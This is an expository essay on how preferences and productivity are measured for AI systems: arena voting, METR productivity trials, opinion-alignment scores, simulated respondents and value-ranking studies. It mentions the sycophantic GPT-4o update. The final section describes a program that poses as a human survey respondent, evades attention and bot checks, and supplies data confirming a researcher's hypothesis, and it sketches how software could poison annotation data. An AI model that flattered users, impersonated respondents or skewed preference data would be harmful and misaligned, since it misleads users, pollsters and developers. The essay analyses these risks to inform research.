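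### Which preferences to follow

Researchers disagree about what an AI system should follow when people's choices, words and longer-run interests conflict. The case for following choices rests on results like those of Ellis and Huang. People make choices all the time, and an agent can learn more from even a few of them than from a paragraph of instructions. The main objection is that an agent that learns from choices will learn its user's lapses, such as eating too many chips, along with her tastes, and may then make the lapses easier to repeat. This danger is probably small for an agent that chooses between lotteries or flights, where people weigh the options, and much larger for one that decides what to show a user next.

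By stating their wishes, people can ask for something other than what they usually do. The man who gambles on long shots has no other way to ask an agent to stop him. But people leave out things that matter to them, as the traveller did with the layover. They can also ask for things without considering what they would have to give up, much as they overstate what they would pay when they won't actually have to pay it. The Twitter study suggests that people may also deliberately ask for less of the other side's views, so following their wishes would not necessarily make them better informed.

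Others would have AI systems follow considered judgment, meaning what a person wants when she has time to think. Kleinberg and colleagues build this into their model by treating the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. That is a choice about which preferences should count, and their mathematics can't justify it. Someone who resolves in January to watch only documentaries may be mistaken about what she enjoys. A platform also can't observe considered judgment directly, so it has to ask, and the answer may be a constructed preference that would be different next week.

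Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences of any kind are the wrong thing to follow. One target of their criticism is an assumption common in machine learning about how people choose:

probability of choosing an option ∝ e^(β × expected utility)

When β is zero, people choose at random, and as β grows, they choose the best option more reliably. The Bradley-Terry formula in reward models has the same form. It allows for random mistakes, but not for the systematic ones that can make choices a poor guide to what people want.

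Their deeper objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and these values may not fit on a single scale. A woman deciding whether to tell a friend that his novel is bad has to weigh honesty against kindness, and she may have no fixed rate for trading one for the other. A reward model gives each reply a single score, which assumes that such a rate exists. Preferences can also be malicious, and a theory on which an assistant should satisfy them provides no way to decide which ones are acceptable.

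Tan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, as we expect of a doctor or an accountant. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, which sometimes means telling a user what she doesn't want to hear. Everyone with a stake in a system would help negotiate its standards. This proposal explains what was wrong with the GPT-4o update better than users' preferences in the moment can, since the users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI already had such a standard. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company hadn't tested the update against that part of the document.

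It is hard to decide who should set the standards. OpenAI wrote its own, and its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes that no single default personality can suit 500 million weekly users across every culture. Tan and colleagues raise this problem and argue that the standards should rest on agreement between people with different values, rather than on adding up their preferences. But finding out what people would agree to still means asking them, and their answers could depend on how the question is worded or who is listening. The members of a panel might well decide that assistants should correct their users, and then give low ratings to one that corrected them. Those ratings alone wouldn't show that the panel had chosen the wrong standard.

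## Surveys and self-reports used to evaluate AI systems

Companies often evaluate an AI tool by asking its users how much it helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compared such judgments with measured times. The study recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Claude models from early 2025 in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant.

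Before the coin toss, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they believed AI had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% range of 2% to 39% longer.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged how AI affected the time a task took. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. Some said that working this way took less effort, and people may remember the saved effort better than the time they spent waiting.

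The measured times were also self-reports, though simpler ones. Developers wrote down how long each task had taken, usually with a screen recording to check against. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the same data support a slowdown of 19%, 24% or 34%, depending on the calculation, and with so few developers, one cautious method gives a range that just includes zero. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the data can't show how often AI helped. It could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks. The evidence that developers overestimated AI's benefit is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown, because they would still have been wrong by 20 percentage points if AI had made no difference.

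People sometimes underestimate how much time AI saves them and sometimes overestimate it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, in which developers finished a standard exercise 56% faster but thought they had gained about 35%. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which used simple mental tasks, people predicted that they would need 99 seconds without AI and took 94. With AI, they predicted 43 seconds and took 86. They expected to save 56 seconds but saved about 7, a saving that could be due to chance. Nearly all of the error was in their predictions of how long the tasks would take with AI.

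### Trials with newer tools

The 19% figure applies to early 2025 tools used by people who knew their code unusually well. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more).

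METR (2026) considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI saves 60% of the time on half of them and none on the other half. The true saving is 30%, but if she holds back two thirds of the tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving will be 15%.

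These developers valued the tools enough to turn down paid work, but that doesn't show the tools saved time, because a tool that makes work more pleasant is also worth keeping.

Newer experiments avoid some of these difficulties by setting everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. They were randomly assigned to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. No one had to work without AI, which should make recruitment easier, but the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) tested a design tool on three tasks. The tool cut the time by 27%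 on one and 32% on another, and had no clear effect on the third. Together, these results suggest that recent tools often save time, but that the amount varies greatly with the work.

### Twelve times as productive

In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 programmers, researchers and managers how much they gained from using AI. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded.

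A worker can honestly report that AI has made her much faster but has only slightly increased the value of her work. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week on analysis, where AI doesn't help her, and the other half building charts that would have taken 180 hours by hand. The same output would have taken 200 hours without AI, so she is five times as fast. But she would never have spent 180 hours on charts, and they may make her week's work only slightly more valuable. A company that asks about speed and treats the answer as a measure of value will greatly overestimate what it has gained.

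METR also found signs of exaggeration. Seven people claimed on two or more questions that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial, which could have made them more accurate or too pessimistic. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may overrepresent enthusiasts.

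Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls and interviews, users of its most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and estimated that its models' benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered them with little effort.

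The polls and the benchmark scores don't necessarily conflict. If AI makes someone 12 times as fast at half of her work and doesn't speed up the other half, she finishes the whole about 1.8 times as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

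Other surveys ask what people would give up to keep their AI tools. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers said they would trade 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep their coding agents for three months. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. These trades are hypothetical, so the answers have the usual weaknesses of hypothetical payments. The OpenAI researchers were also offering their employer's resources rather than their own. METR proposes taking the tools away from some respondents for a month, with a known probability, so that the answers have consequences.

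### Votes between two answers

Public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, evaluate models by users' preferences. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the one she prefers. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests. A 10-point lead means 51.4%, so models ranked next to each other can be almost impossible to tell apart.

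Votes on AI answers record which answer people like. A visitor who asks about a tax rule because she doesn't know it can't easily tell which answer is correct, and she votes before acting on either. The rankings therefore don't directly measure accuracy, as *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) points out. It studied Compar:IA, a voting site backed by the French government, and found that bold text and a varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with winning.

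LMArena began adjusting for length and formatting in 2024, and its ranking changed. But as with reward models, users' choices alone can't show how much of the effect was bias.

*RSI Arena* (2026) compared 795 votes on ten models with the models' results on other tests. Ratings from the votes correlated with overall progress on the benchmarks (0.73) and with the median length of a model's answers (0.78). Among the benchmarks, the correlation was highest for WildBench (0.95) and Arena-Hard (0.85), in which a language model judges chat answers and may favor the same kinds of answers as the voters. For two mathematics competitions, where answers are either right or wrong, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.30, but with only ten models, neither differs clearly from zero. Adjusting the ratings for style reduced their correlation with length only to 0.72. The adjustment may have been incomplete,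 or the models that wrote more may have been better.

Voters don't always favour longer replies. In *SocialArena* (2026), where annotators judged role-playing by detailed criteria and had to justify each choice, the longer reply won only 51% of the time. The criteria may have reduced the preference for length, but the replies were also short and their median difference in length was three tokens (words or parts of words), so annotators had little extra length to reward. They favoured the second reply over the first by 44% to 39%, so the order of the options matters here too.

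Developers can also influence a ranking by choosing what to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. It also found that the site showed companies' closed models to voters more often than openly available ones, a finding recounted in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). This gave those companies more data for tuning. If a company enters ten equally good versions and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, luck alone will make the highest rating about 15 points too high on average.

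In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The version that people could download ranked far lower when the site tested it. Votes can still separate a strong model from a weak one, and they cover questions that test writers might not think to ask. But they are a poor basis for choosing between models of similar quality, or for work in which a pleasant answer can be wrong.

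### Scoring a model against the public

Some researchers want to know whose opinions a model's answers resemble. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. They recorded the probability that a model assigned to each option and compared these probabilities with the shares of Americans who had chosen it. For a question with two options, the score is

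score = 1 − |model's probability of yes − share of people who said yes|

On average, the models' answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ from each other. Models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal and well-educated people. They also often put almost all the probability on one option, as if everyone in a group agreed.

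The test treats the survey results as the correct answers, so faults in the survey affect the scores. In Rugg's experiment on speeches against democracy, 54% of people with an opinion supported a ban when the wording was "forbid", and 75% did when it was "not allow". A model that supports the ban with a probability of 54% under both wordings scores 1.00 against the "forbid" data but 0.79 against the "not allow" data, so it gets a lower score for being more consistent than the public.

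Non-attitudes cause a similar problem. In the annotator example, people with no view answer at random and lower the share saying yes from 80% to 68%. A model that exactly reproduces the answers of people who do have a view would score 0.88, and it could score 1.00 only by reproducing the random answers too.

The models' own answers also depend on wording, but differently from people's. *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja et al., 2024) tested nine models with classic survey manipulations, including swapping "forbid" and "allow". The models generally failed to shift as people do, and often shifted in response to changes that hardly affect people, such as typing errors. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner) found that many models favoured an option because of its position or letter. After the researchers shuffled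 the options to correct for this, the answers were close to uniformly random, and the models appeared to agree most with whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. A high agreement score can therefore mean only that a group is divided and the model is answering almost at random.

### Simulated respondents

Other researchers use models to predict what particular people would answer. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later. On the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, the model matched people's first answers about 69% of the time, and people matched their own first answers about 81% of the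 time. Park and colleagues divided one by the other:

normalised accuracy = 0.69 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.85

It is sensible to measure a model's accuracy against people's own consistency, because no one should expect a model to predict a person's answers perfectly when that person changes some of them within two weeks. But a score of 0.85 does not mean that the model captured 85% of what people think.

Suppose each person answering a yes-or-no survey has a firm view on half the questions and tosses a coin on the rest. If asked again, people will repeat 75% of their answers. A model that correctly predicts 70% of the firm views and 50% of the coin tosses will be right 60% of the time. Its normalised accuracy, which is its accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their answers, is 0.60 ÷ 0.75, or 0.80. Guessing would score 0.67. If we subtract the 50% expected from guessing from both figures,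 the ratio falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.25, or 0.40. On questions where everyone tosses a coin, the model and the person both score 50%, so the normalised accuracy is a perfect 1.00.

The ratio can also exceed 1. A man who leans towards yes and says yes 80% of the time will give the same answer twice in 68% of cases. A model that always predicts yes for him will be right 80% of the time, for a ratio of 1.18. The model predicts his answer better than his own previous answer does because its predictions don't include the random variation in his answers.

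It is more useful to compare the interview-based score of 0.85 with the score of a model given less information. When Park and colleagues supplied only basic facts such as age, sex, race and politics, normalised accuracy was 0.71, so the interview added about 14 points. This is a real gain, but smaller than a reader might infer from the 0.85 alone.

Later tests have had less success simulating individuals. For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng, Toubia and colleagues gave a model people's answers to hundreds of questions, then compared its simulated answers with the same people's real answers in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's real and simulated answers averaged only about 0.2, and the simulated answers varied less than the real ones. The extra detail about each person helped the model predict who would score higher than whom, but did little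 to improve its predictions of exact answers or of the average across people.

Averages can be easier to simulate, but they aren't reliable either. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT rate political groups as thousands of imaginary Americans. The overall averages were close to those in a real survey, but the ratings varied too little, and the relationships between personal characteristics and ratings were often wrong. Small changes to the prompt altered the results, and so did repeating the same prompt three months later. Most surveys are meant to compare groups, and a researcher who used simulated data for this could easily find differences that don't exist. Simulated answers may still help researchers test a questionnaire before they pay people to complete it.

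### A model's principles and its choices

Researchers have also looked for a gap between stated and revealed preferences in AI models. Chiu and colleagues (2025) took 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. They ranked the values once by asking models which of two values mattered more, and again by the models' choices in dilemmas where each possible action served different values. Nottingham, who reviewed this and two similar studies, notes that Chiu and colleagues compared the two rankings for only two models.

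Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, a paper that Nottingham co-wrote, extended the comparison to 24 models. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values, 16, and d is the difference between a value's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

When models had to choose one of the two options every time, agreement varied widely. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, ρ was about 0.2, meaning that a value's position typically differed by about six places. Mahajan and colleagues then allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers to the abstract questions, and ranked the values using only the answers that favored one option. The same model's ρ rose to about 0.7, a typical difference of three or four places. When they also allowed neutral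 answers to the dilemmas, ρ fell to around zero or below for many models.

Forced choices had evidently made much indifference look like priorities, as they do when annotators have no "no preference" option. Dropping the neutral answers removes that noise but can leave too few answers to rank the values. The share of neutral answers to the abstract questions ranged from 48% to 100%. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 95% of them leaves six answers to rank all 16 values. The correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model's choices contradict its principles.

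"Depends" may also be the best answer. A doctor who won't rank honesty above privacy in general doesn't contradict herself by protecting a patient's privacy in one case and telling an unwelcome truth in another. In the study, the measured gap depended heavily on the method, and its true size remains unclear. Giving a model its own ranking of values as an instruction did not reliably bring its choices into line with that ranking, and it made agreement worse for the Claude models.

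The dilemmas are a doubtful measure of revealed preference because the model's choice has no consequences. The model reads a description and names an action, much as a person might answer a question about an imaginary purchase. Nottingham lists two alternatives: letting models act in games or economic experiments, and studying records of real use, most of which developers hold.

### Software in the panel

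Online surveys also depend on the respondents being people. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), by the political scientist Sean Westwood, describes a program that takes surveys by itself. It adopts a persona with a given age, education and politics, keeps track of its earlier answers, and writes in a style that suits the persona's education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also got past questions designed to detect machines, by declining tasks that few people could do.

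Software can push every answer in one direction, whereas careless people answer more or less at random. In a poll of 1,600 people, a candidate with a two-point lead is ahead by 32 people, so 33 fake respondents who all choose the opponent would reverse the result. Westwood found that between 10 and 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have been enough to flip each of seven national polls before the 2024 American election. The program could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and supply data that confirmed it.

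Westwood showed what such a program can do but didn't measure how many are already in panels. The evidence that people get help from chatbots is better. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), about a third of participants on one popular platform said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers on a summarising job had used one. Recruiting people by postal address, as Pew does, makes it much harder for one operator to create hundreds of fake respondents, but it doesn't stop a real person from pasting a question into a chatbot.

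Companies that collect preference data also hire many of their annotators online, and they would find it harder to notice software answering in place of people. Suppose that 55% of human annotators prefer the shorter of two replies, but software answers for one annotator in ten and always picks the longer. The longer reply then wins 50.5% of the comparisons, and a reward model trained on them learns the opposite of what most people prefer. Repeating some items, the cheapest check on human annotators, would not reveal the software, because it can give the same answer every time. If a company gave more weight to consistent annotators, it would give the most weight to the accounts run by software.
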